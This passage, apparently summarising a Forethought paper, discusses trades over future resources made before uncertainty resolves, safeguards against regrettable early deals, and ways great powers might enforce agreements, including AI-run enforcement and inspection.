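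People can also move resources to the situations they care about most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that further reflection will vindicate a moral theory on which each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good as usual. Ana cares only about doing good, while Ben values resources equally whether or not the theory is vindicated. Without a trade, each will have 50 units in either case. If Ben promises Ana all of his units if the theory is vindicated, in return for 6 of hers otherwise, the expected value of her resources rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his rises from 50 to 50.4. Both give the theory the same 10% chance, so the trade does not depend on differing beliefs.

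Ana can't gain much more than this from Ben, since she has already bought everything he will have in the 10% case. In a large market with fair odds, she could sell all her resources in the 90% case and have ten times as much in the 10% case, which would raise the expected value of her resources about ninefold. Even if a unit did 10¹⁰⁰ times as much good in the 10% case, she could gain at most a factor of ten, because the limit is one divided by that case's probability.

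### What is worth waiting for

The main argument for waiting is that people may not yet understand what they are giving up. They may later see that their reasoning was bad even given what they knew at the time. Forethought mentions the vouchers for shares of the national wealth that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

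Forethought therefore suggests several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand a deal, or be allowed to stake only part of what they will eventually own, such as 10%. The parties could also agree that a later AI model will cancel the deal if it judges that the deal was unwise from the start. Someone would then have to distinguish deals that were real mistakes from deals that people regret only because they lost.

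The proof that waiting is harmful covers only news about who will win, not the benefit of finding out what one wants. Great powers can mostly separate the two, because they can fix their shares now and decide later how to use them. Forethought similarly suggests limiting early deals to questions of ownership. Ana can't do this when she stakes resources on a moral theory, because she has to decide how much its truth would matter to her before she has done the reflection that might change her mind. A cap on the stakes is particularly useful for deals like hers.

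### Making the winner pay

Ana and Ben can sign before the draw, but they still need someone to enforce the contract. If future resources are auctioned to the highest bidder, Ana and Ben can put money in escrow today. People treated the first serious proposal to auction radio spectrum as a joke, but the first US spectrum auction later raised more than $600 million, so auctioning future resources may be less far-fetched than it sounds. If governments instead give new resources directly to citizens, today's wealth may be only a tiny part of the total. Ana and Ben would then have to pledge future income, and common-law courts generally don't enforce pledges of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

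Countries have no court above them. A country that is about to gain a decisive advantage also has little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought considers several alternatives:

- The two sides could grow in step, so that neither can gain a decisive lead through a single breach.
- They could sign for a limited period and renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. But the stronger side would demand better terms at that point, and both might race to be the stronger one.
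- Each could hand some power to AI systems that punish any breach, including a breach by the country that built them.
- They could jointly build an impartial force, run by AI, that is strong enough to enforce the agreement on both.

All of these depend on inspection. If one side can build a decisive weapon in secret, growing at the same pace won't protect the other. An AI meant to punish its own country's breaches is no use as a guarantee if the other country can't check what it will do. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

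Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, though. In Forethought's example, a country that keeps the agreement has 5,000 units and a utility of about 3.7. Successfully breaking the agreement raises its utility only to 4. If we assume that a failed attempt leaves it with a single unit, its utility falls to 0, so it should try only if its chance of success is above about 92.5%. A country whose utility is proportional to its resources would try if its chance were above 50%.

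For agreements between great powers, the verdict therefore depends on the second step, whether the other party will comply. Both sides can sign in time, and the gains are large if they dislike risk as much as the example assumes. They need a way to keep the outcome of a breach uncertain enough that the stronger side won't attempt one.
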